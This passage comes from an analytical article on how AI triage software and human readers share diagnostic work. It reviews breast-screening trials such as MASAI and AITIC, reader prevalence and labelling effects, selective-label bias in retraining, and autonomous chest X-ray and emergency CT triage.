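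The errors overlap more in some studies than in others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the first reader had also missed. The AI had flagged the other 13, but the second reader dismissed them. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* found less overlap in Australia. Expert reviewers judged that radiologists had overlooked visible signs in 5 of 12 interval cancers, and the AI gave all 5 its highest score.

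In the 10,000-person example, the overlap can change the result only slightly, because the AI closes two cases with cancer and the loss must therefore be between zero and two cancers. The overlap matters much more when an AI closes many cases with cancer, as Mirai did.

### What a higher share of cancers does to the reader

All of these calculations assume that the expert works the same way once the AI has removed the easy normal cases, but experiments on visual search suggest that this changes how people work. People miss more targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original laboratory finding, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

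Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished between discrimination (the ability to tell images with a target from images without one) and the criterion (the amount of evidence a reader needs before reporting a target). When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their discrimination did not reliably change. A list with more cancers should therefore lead readers to find more of them, but also to recall more healthy people.

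The average may be larger than the effect in clinics. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers left weak results unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and radiologists rarely get feedback that quickly.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a US hospital's reading lists over nine months, and 14 radiologists read them as ordinary cases. Six of those radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers there, compared with 30% in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists and the other eight by at least one. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory,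 a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the higher prevalence of cancer may not fully explain why they missed fewer cancers.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a larger increase in false alarms. Breast radiologists reread 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Sensitivity rose from 61% in the original screening to 81%, but specificity fell from 98% to 67%. The new readers had no earlier images for comparison, which probably contributed to the false alarms.

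Both experiments raised prevalence to 50%, while closing cases in the example raises it only from 0.60% to 1.45%. To make up for the 1.7 cancers lost, the expert's sensitivity on forwarded examinations would have to rise from 85% to about 88%. Whether such a small increase in prevalence can raise sensitivity that much depends on how sensitivity changes with prevalence.

If the effect of prevalence follows the logarithm of the odds of cancer, the change in the example is about a fifth of the change from 1% to 50%. A fifth of the improvement Evans and colleagues measured would be three to four percentage points, enough to cancel the loss. If the effect instead depends on the difference in percentage points, as in the regression by Caruso and colleagues, it would be negligible in the example. Their data can't show which is correct, because the conditions they compared differed by 25 to 48 points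 and few studies used a prevalence below 1%. Evans and colleagues assumed that the cases they added, which raised prevalence in the clinic from about 0.3% to 1%, would not affect the readers. That increase is proportionally larger than the one in the example.

Bernstein and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by calculating what would happen if radiologists found an extra 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the forwarded cancers they used to miss. At 30%, the lower threshold would cause no net loss, because the radiologists would find about 39 more cancers and 30 would be lost. The higher threshold would still lose 121. These percentages are hypothetical, and a service that relies on them should first measure how its own readers respond to a shorter list.

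It should also measure false alarms. If the expert in the example wrongly recalls more than 10% of the healthy people whose examinations the AI forwards, the total will exceed the 398 recalled under the old workflow. A Spanish programme whose radiologists read only about a third of examinations found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

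Adding artificial cancers to the list to make readers more alert can also increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when researchers did this in simulated screening, people found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%.

### What a low-risk label does to the reader

A cautious service might have experts read the 6,000 low-risk examinations anyway, with a label showing that the AI considers them normal. The experts might then find the two cancers, but the label may make this less likely. If it reduces the chance of finding each cancer from a half to a quarter, the service pays for 6,000 readings and finds half a cancer on average.

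*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher rate than the example's 2 in 6,000. If errors were as rare as in the example, readers would have even less reason to doubt the label.

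The Swedish radiologists read the same mammograms again, this time with real AI results, which the researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. One reader changed 66 assessments from suspicious to normal, 25 of them for women with cancer, and the other changed 102, 32 of them for women with cancer. The AI moved the radiologists back towards the balance of errors typical of ordinary screening, which prevented many false alarms but was unsuitable for a list where half the women had cancer.

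Results from the German screening programme are harder to interpret. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. In the control group, where they read without AI support, the rate was 2.3. The tag may have led them to overlook cancers, but they sent almost the same share of these examinations to a consensus meeting in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), so they don't seem to have dismissed the tagged ones automatically. The groups also differed from the start. The software tagged 59% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53% in the control group, a difference that *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* attributes to a bias in reading behaviour.

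The German software also had a "safety net", which warned radiologists about suspicious examinations. It works like a parallel test, since it can add a recall but never prevents a reading. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, and 204 of the women in these accepted cases had breast cancer.

A service could show such warnings without labelling the other examinations. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared the two approaches with 152 participants who were not medical experts, each of whom looked for simulated cancers in 300 mammograms. People missed more cancers when every image carried a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent", than when messages appeared only on suspicious images. The messages were wrong a third of the time, and one image in ten had a cancer, so the size of the effect may differ in screening. But leaving low-risk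 images unlabelled takes no extra work and gives the reader less reason to stop looking.

Showing the computer's marks late, as in MASAI, can also help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that when people searched the image before seeing the marks, they missed fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms.

### Longer chains and errors in one group

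Ordinary double reading combines the two designs, with two readers in parallel and then a consensus meeting in series. In the original screening of the women Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied, at least one reader flagged 241 of the 379 cancers, and the meeting recalled 232 of them. The meeting dismissed nine flagged cancers but cut false alarms among the 379 healthy women from 17 to 6.

If the 10,000-person workflow ended with a meeting that kept the same 96% of cancers, overall sensitivity would be 0.967 × 0.85 × 0.96, or 79%. Small losses at each stage add up, so five stages that each keep 95% of the cancers they receive will together keep only 77%. Each percentage must be measured on the cancers that reach that stage, because a consensus meeting's sensitivity for visible abnormalities may be much higher than for subtle ones.

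As with conformal lists, a good overall figure can hide poor results for one group of patients. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people have had breast surgery, 6 of them have cancer, and both cancers that the AI closes are in this group. The AI's sensitivity is still 96.7% overall, but 67% for this group and 100% for everyone else. If surgery also makes the images harder for the expert to read, and the expert finds only 70% of the remaining cancers in this group, the AI and expert together find 47% of the group's cancers.

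Such shared errors do occur. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers in the breast. Radiologists had missed 18 cancers in these patients. The AI gave 8 of them a low score and marked the right place in only 3, so it would have been little help as a second reader. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 6 of the 7 cancers the AI missed were in women with dense breasts.

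A rule that treats one group differently can concentrate the losses in that group. In Norwegian data, closing examinations with scores 1 to 7 for everyone would remove 70,447 examinations and 21 of the cancers that radiologists had found, or 3 per 10,000 examinations removed. Bergan and colleagues also considered closing scores 8 and 9 for women in the two densest of four breast-density groups. This would remove another 6,172 examinations and 12 cancers, or 19 per 10,000. Together, the two steps would remove only 4.8% of the cancers radiologists had found, so a service that looked only at the total might not notice the higher rate of loss among women with denser breasts. A service should calculate losses separately for each group before setting a threshold.

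### Missing labels when the AI learns from its own workflow

Developers often retrain an AI on the decisions experts have made since the last version, but these records are incomplete when the AI closes some cases itself. In the example, the 4,000 forwarded examinations have an expert's decision and the 6,000 closed ones have none. If the developer leaves out the closed examinations, the new version learns nothing from the two cancers missed among them. If the developer labels them all normal, the new version learns to treat those two cancers as healthy tissue. The 8.7 cancers that the expert missed cause the same problem, because the expert's decisions also label them normal.

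Missing labels also distort measurements of accuracy. The expert confirms cancers only in examinations that the AI forwards, so the AI's sensitivity will appear to be 100% until cancers are found in patients whose examinations it closed. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes an error in the opposite direction. Once a service uses a model to skip tests whose results are almost certain, most of the cases that get labels are ambiguous, so the model may appear to get worse even though it is working as intended.

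Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard statistical corrections often fail to solve it. The paper proposes a partial remedy for kinds of case on which experts consistently agree, which is to use the experts' decision in place of the missing outcome. A hospital could do this with records from before it installed the AI, but the closed cases have no expert decision.

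Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that a model trained on selected patients can rank the other patients in the wrong order. They trained three models to predict from heart tracings (ECGs) which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, but only patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test had labels. Performance is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days.

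The explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore look like a sign of danger, and the model learns this false pattern. Part of the drop could come from using a different outcome for the untested patients, but another comparison supports this explanation. Models trained to recognise types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 among the same untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, scored 0.31.

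An AI that closes cases using only the image creates a less severe problem. It treats similar-looking images the same way whether or not the patient has other signs of disease, so it leaves a gap in the data but doesn't reverse the pattern. The pattern can still reverse if the developer later adds the closed cases in which cancer caused symptoms. Labelled low-score images would then come mostly from women with cancer, and a new version of the AI could learn to treat clear images as suspicious.

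In simulations, Schubert and colleagues corrected the reversal by weighting each patient based on the true probability of being tested, which took into account information the model could not see. That probability is hard to know when doctors choose whom to test. A screening service can set it directly by sending a random share of closed cases to an expert, which also checks the AI. If it sends 5%, each of those cases counts twenty times in training, so the new version learns from low-risk images in their true proportions.

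## What breast screening trials found

Old screening records can show which cancers an AI would have missed by closing cases as normal, but not how radiologists read mammograms after software has sorted them. Four recent studies tested AI in working screening programmes. In order from least to most decided by the AI alone, they are PRAIM in Germany, GEMINI in Scotland, MASAI in Sweden and AITIC in Spain.

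### Warnings and additional readings

In the German programme PRAIM, the AI made no decisions by itself, and radiologists still read the examinations it tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tagged 57% of the examinations as normal, rated 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unclassified.

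The "safety net" warnings marked the suspicious area, but appeared only after a radiologist had read the images without help and called them unsuspicious. Accepted warnings led to 541 recalls, 38% of which found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. The paper counts all 204 of these cancers as ones radiologists would otherwise have missed, although the other radiologist reading the same images might have caught some.

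PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to open it in the AI viewer or their usual one. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer, and in 59% of these examinations only one did. Some radiologists preferred the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and the usual viewer for the others, which left a higher share of cancers in the control group.

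The researchers corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that both groups had a similar mix of readers and AI results. Before the adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of 8%, and recalls were 16% higher with AI. After the adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI and recalls were 2.5% lower.

Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and a test on a pretend intervention found almost no effect, as it should have. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how tired a radiologist was when choosing a viewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) rates the certainty of the evidence from PRAIM and similar non-randomised studies as very low.

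GEMINI, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), followed 10,889 women screened in and around Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers reviewed the images again with the AI's marks.

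The senior readers reviewed 1,345 flagged examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that ordinary reading had found. They dismissed the other 1,290, more than half of them because there was no notable change from an earlier mammogram. The researchers suggest that software able to compare mammograms with earlier ones would waste less of the readers' time.

Because the AI had run on every examination, de Vries and colleagues could also simulate other ways of using it. They specified 17 workflows before collecting any data, and these four show the range:

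| Workflow | Readings | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional review of AI flags (live) | +6% | +10.4% | +11.3% |
| AI replaces the second reader if it agrees with the first that the examination is normal | −37% | no change | −12.2% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −44% | one fewer | −5.8% |
| AI confirms normal results, plus additional review | −31% | +10.4% | −0.8% |

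The last row shows the researchers' main workflow. Its 31% saving applies if one person does each additional review, and falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. The live study used two or three, so a service copying it should expect a saving closer to the lower figures.

The simulations also assume that first readers would work the same way if they knew that software might replace the second reader. The AI could not process about one examination in ten, and the results don't apply to those women. Scottish women attend screening every three years, and the interval cancers are not yet known. All 17 workflows keep a human first reader for every examination, so GEMINI provides evidence for using fewer readers but not for letting AI close cases without one.

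### One reader or two in MASAI

Of the four, only MASAI assigned women to the AI at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the AI group, the 7.2% of examinations that Transpara scored 10 had two readers, and those with lower scores had one. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations they would read.

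Radiologists in the AI group could see the score from the start. The software marked suspicious areas only for scores of 8 or more, and the marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they clearly felt free to overrule the software.

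The table combines these results with the final ones from Gommers and colleagues, who followed the women for two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
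| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard. A difference this small could easily be chance, although AuntMinnie described it as a reduction in interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging, but the trial did not formally test this difference.

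AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening than were found in the control group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. In total, about 420 cancers were found in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, and this gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

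Double reading would probably have found most of those 65 additional cancers at a later screen, or they would never have caused symptoms. The evidence on which is more common is mixed. Among cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the AI group had 12 more high-grade cancers and no more low-grade ones, which suggests useful early detection. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Results from the next screening round should help, because if the AI group's additional cancers were found early, that group should have fewer cancers left to find.

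The sensitivity figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the control group had as many cancers as the AI group and 65 of them went undetected, its true sensitivity was about 62%, and the AI improved it by 18 points. If the 65 extra cancers found in the AI group were harmless and we leave them out, that group's sensitivity was about 77%, a gain of only 3 points. The reported gain of 6.7 points lies between these two figures.

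In their Swedish cost model, Lyth and colleagues assumed that every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer. In MASAI the ratio was closer to one in seven, although the estimate is imprecise. The model therefore probably overestimates the savings on treatment.

MASAI also can't show which part of the procedure produced the gain, because the AI group differed from the control group in three ways: most examinations had one reader instead of two, readers knew the AI score, and they could see AI marks on the more suspicious images. Having only one reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the marks helped readers find a larger number of others. A group with two readers and AI marks on every suspicious examination would have shown what the second reader adds when marks are available.

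The researchers intended the scores themselves to change how radiologists read. They hoped a low score would make them less likely to recall healthy women and a high score would make them less likely to miss cancers, much like the prevalence effect in laboratory studies. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the software on the control group's examinations to test this.

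Practice with the software may also matter. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (244 compared with 203). Subtracting these from the final totals leaves about 94 and 59 cancers among the last 26,000 women, a gain of nearly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the later group had so few cancers.

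Other screening services may get different results, because MASAI used one AI product, one brand of mammography machine and radiologists who recall only about 2% of women, a low rate by international standards. The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that Transpara's version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. Ciurescu and colleagues list unfinished randomised trials of 150,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States, which should show how far MASAI's results apply elsewhere.

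MASAI is strong evidence that a service can cut its readings by 44% with AI support and find at least as many cancers. It does not show that a service can leave examinations unread. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final results, said in a statement quoted by AJMC, a US managed care journal, that the study doesn't support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

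### Closing low-risk cases in AITIC

AITIC tested a workflow that removes this last reader for low-risk examinations. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of applying two strategies to each of 31,301 women in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 classified low-risk examinations (scores 1 to 7) as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives this cut-off and the detailed counts.

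The AI strategy closed 19,917 examinations without human reading, which cut the number of human readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without it, an increase of 15.2%. The share of women recalled rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%, which was more than the 5% allowed by the trial's standard.

Two radiologists also read all the closed examinations under the standard strategy, so no woman had to depend on the AI alone, and the researchers could count the cancers that closing those examinations would have missed. A randomised trial with different women in each group would not have shown which closed examinations a radiologist would have recalled.

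Both strategies found the same 174 cancers. The AI strategy found another 54 that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. Of those 24, 11 were in closed examinations and 13 were in examinations that radiologists had read with AI support. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page from ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. This leaves out the other 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and including them makes the comparison 24 to 54.

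The overall gain of 30 cancers combines two effects. Having AI close low-risk examinations lost 11 cancers, while AI support for the radiologists gained 54 and lost 13, a net gain of 41. The overall gain therefore came entirely from supported reading. If two radiologists had also read the low-risk examinations, with AI support kept for the rest, the service would have found 239 cancers, but the extra 39,834 readings would have found only 11 of them, or one for about every 3,600 readings.

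Having one radiologist read these examinations, as in MASAI, would halve the number of readings. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of the 11 cases, which must mean 10 of them. A single reader would therefore have found about six of the 11 cancers on average.

The rise in recalls also came from the supported reading, since closed examinations do not lead to recalls. The programme's rules probably contributed. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study in Córdoba, explains that either reader there can recall a woman without a consensus meeting to review the decision. In MASAI, where radiologists could take difficult cases to such a meeting, AI support led to only seven more false alarms.

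PRAIM supports this explanation. It simulated closing every examination tagged normal, which would have cut readings by 56.7% and recalls by 15% compared with the control group. The gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Radiologists in the AI group had recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged normal, and 20 of these women had cancer. Closing cases can therefore spare many healthy women a recall, provided that AI support doesn't create as many new false alarms among the forwarded cases.

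The 11 missed cancers in AITIC include only those that a standard reader found, and others may have gone unnoticed in the closed examinations. The number of interval cancers under the AI strategy is unknown because women could be treated if either strategy found a cancer, so we can't tell when it would have been found under the other strategy alone. The study also can't show whether women would keep attending if a computer alone had cleared their last examination. In March 2026, the product's European certification did not cover this use.

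### Which results support closing cases

A service deciding whether to close low-scoring examinations needs to know how many cancers radiologists would find in them, and several studies provide this number. AITIC allows separate estimates for ordinary mammography and for tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a series of thin slices. The last row comes from a simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues on Swedish tomosynthesis records. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes this simulation in a meta-analysis. For both imaging methods in AITIC and for the Swedish simulation, I estimated the number of closed examinations from the reported reduction in readings.

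| Study and type of image | Low-risk examinations | Cancers radiologists found in them | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group, mammography | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, control group, mammography | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Norwegian records, scores 1 to 7, mammography | 70,447 | 21 | 3.0 |
| AITIC, scores 1 to 7, mammography | about 10,800 | 2 | about 2 |
| AITIC, scores 1 to 7, tomosynthesis | about 9,100 | 9 | about 10 |
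| Swedish simulation, scores up to 3, tomosynthesis | about 7,200 | 6 | about 8 |

Double reading pays for itself when it finds more than 5 cancers per 10,000 examinations, using the earlier assumptions of €5 for a reading and €20,000 for a missed cancer. All four mammography results are below that level, and both tomosynthesis results are above it. Tomosynthesis images usually take longer to read, which raises the break-even point, so closing these examinations could still be reasonable where reading is expensive.

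The mammography results support closing roughly the lower half of examinations by AI score, or somewhat more, in programmes like these. This conclusion relies mostly on PRAIM and the Norwegian records, because AITIC's mammography figure is based on only two cancers and the true rate could be nearly 7 per 10,000. The rates are averages across a range of scores, so a service should separately check the rate at the highest score it plans to close. The normal tag may have influenced readers in PRAIM's AI group, so the control group's 2.3 is the safer figure for planning.

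The evidence on tomosynthesis is weaker and less consistent. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations in which AI triage could have removed about 70% of readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The Swedish simulation removed 49% of readings and missed 4.7% of the cancers. A service that uses tomosynthesis should test the product on its own records before using it to close any cases.

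### Comparing workflows across studies

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations to compare three ways of using AI. Their search ended in January 2024, so the analysis includes MASAI's early results but none from PRAIM, GEMINI or AITIC. Most of the studies are simulations using old records. The table shows changes from each programme's usual reading, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

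| Role of the AI | Studies | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: decides how many people read, if any | 5 | +2% (−2% to +7%) | −11% (−18% to −4%) |
| Replaces one of two readers | 6 | −2% (−8% to +5%) | +12% (−10% to +39%) |
| Shows marks to radiologists who read everything | 2 | +31% (−10% to +91%) | −3% (−28% to +31%) |

Triage looks best here, but the category combines workflows that close cases with MASAI, which closed none. MASAI found 20% more cancers in its early results, while three of the four simulations that closed cases found slightly fewer than the original readers. The fourth found 3% more, but its software could also recall women directly. A simulation that only closes cases can't find any cancer the original readers missed, because it reuses their recorded decisions for the remaining cases. The pooled result therefore shows that careful thresholds can keep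 the losses small, but it doesn't show that closing cases improves detection.

Sossavi and colleagues also warn that replacing a reader with AI may only move the work to arbitration, where another radiologist settles disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. In one Australian simulation, arbitrations quadrupled from a low level, adding about 15 per 100 examinations. The service would still avoid 100 of the 200 initial readings for those examinations. Ciurescu and colleagues put the net reduction in work in that study at 41%, even with the extra arbitration.

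### AI as the only reader

Four of the 13 studies also tested AI alone, but Sossavi and colleagues left those results out of the pooled figures because they saw no equivalent in clinical practice. The largest prospective test was ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI and two radiologists each read the examinations of 55,581 Swedish women. AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for the two radiologists. It led to recalls for 1.55% of women, compared with 2.93% for the radiologists.

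People were still involved in producing those figures. When the readers disagreed, a human consensus meeting decided whether to recall the woman, and it could dismiss the AI's false alarms. The figures are therefore better evidence for a form of partial automation, in which the AI closes most examinations and radiologists review the few it flags, than for full automation.

Without such a meeting, false alarms are the main obstacle. Across nine studies, Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that AI alone has a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. That sensitivity is close to the 73.8% that double reading reached in MASAI, although they consider it well below that of double reading. The difference in specificity is much larger. If 70 of 10,000 women had cancer, AI alone would recall about 750 healthy women, compared with about 150 for double reading at its MASAI specificity. These comparisons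 are rough because the nine studies chose their thresholds in different ways.

A direct comparison on the same women is more favourable to AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the British screening service. The AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%, though the AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. On these figures, the AI was the better single reader. Both sensitivities are low partly because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening.

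When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. A badly set threshold mostly changes the workload in a service with human readers, but it changes which women the service recalls if the AI is the only reader.

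## How the division works in other diagnostic settings

A breast-screening reader looks for one disease in people who are nearly all healthy, and a few days' delay rarely matters. Few other diagnostic services are like this. A chest X-ray can show dozens of problems, and a patient with a bleed in the brain may need treatment within the hour. These differences affect which cases the software can close, and in emergency care it usually closes none.

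### Chest X-rays: reporting normal images

The routing rule for chest X-rays resembles the one tested in AITIC. If the software finds no sign of abnormality, it reports the image as normal and no radiologist reads it. Every other image goes to a radiologist as before. The rule is attractive because there are so many X-rays to report. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

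A normal chest X-ray is much harder to confirm than a normal mammogram because the software has to rule out every important finding, not just signs of cancer. Suppose it checks for 20 findings and correctly rules out each one in 98% of people who don't have it. If its false alarms are independent, it will clear a healthy person of all 20 only 67% of the time (0.98^20). With 50 findings, that falls to 36%. False alarms overlap in practice, so the real drop is smaller, but the problem still appears in published results. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity was above 99% but specificity was only 28% to 67%.

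Doctors also disagree about which findings matter. Old scarring may be unimportant in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease but worth investigating in a young one. After an operation, the reader has to distinguish expected changes from those that need urgent treatment. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the image is clear. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on which findings matter before any service closes cases, and manufacturers to publish the definition they used.

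The best-known estimates come from Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark. Their 2023 study tested ChestLink, a commercial product from Oxipit, on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals. The software made no major mistake that Plesner could find, but it could have saved the hospitals from reading only 7.8% of all the images, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*. AuntMinnie reported that it could have removed up to 28% of the normal images. The two percentages imply that fewer than three in ten of the X-rays were normal.

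The share of chest X-rays that the software can close depends heavily on which patients are X-rayed. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports a share of 11.6% among outpatients. The share could be larger in preventive check-ups, where *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the proportion of abnormal images at 1% to 20%. If one image in ten is abnormal and the software again clears 28% of the normal ones, it would close about a quarter of all images.

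A second Danish study, from 2024, used X-rays of 1,961 patients with a median age of 72, also from four hospitals (RSNA describes the design). It classified images as "remarkable" or "unremarkable" instead of abnormal or normal. An unremarkable image may show minor findings of no clinical importance, so more images can qualify for closing. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three thresholds. The table applies these results to 1,000 remarkable and 1,000 unremarkable images.

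| Remarkable images closed by mistake | Unremarkable images closed | Remarkable share of the images added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 471 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 527 | 15% |

The last step is not worth taking, because 10 of the 66 additional images it closes show something important. A service that looked only at the total might still accept missing 2% of remarkable images, particularly since the original radiology reports had missed nearly 13%.

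When set to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, the software made more critical misses than the radiologists did, and its mistakes were on average potentially more serious for the patient. Plesner attributed this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's situation, which the software did not do. A service therefore has to grade misses by severity as well as count them.

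Both studies used past images, and Plesner called for a prospective test before widespread use. Another of his studies compared AI products with radiologists on specific lung diseases. The software is good at identifying normal X-rays, he said in RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses". ChestLink has European certification for reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist. In the UK, radiation rules still require a person to sign every report, so a service there could use the software to sort images but not to issue final reports on its own.

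### Emergency CT: changing only the order

In emergency CT, the software only reorders the queue. It moves scans to the front if they may show a stroke, a brain bleed or a blood clot in the lungs.

Thompson and colleagues give typical values for working out the effect. One radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average, and 10% of patients have the emergency condition. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 FDA-cleared products. With these values, the software flags 19.4% of scans, about half of them correctly. The radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives.

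Let ρ be the load, meaning the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up. Without software, the average wait in minutes is

10 × ρ / (1 − ρ)

At a load of 80%, the average wait is 40 minutes. Flagged scans wait only for other flagged scans, so their load is 0.194 × 0.80, or 15.5%. The same formula then gives them a wait of 1.8 minutes. Reordering doesn't add reading capacity, so the average over all patients is still 40 minutes, and unflagged patients wait 49 minutes.

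| Load | Wait without software | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Average saved per emergency |
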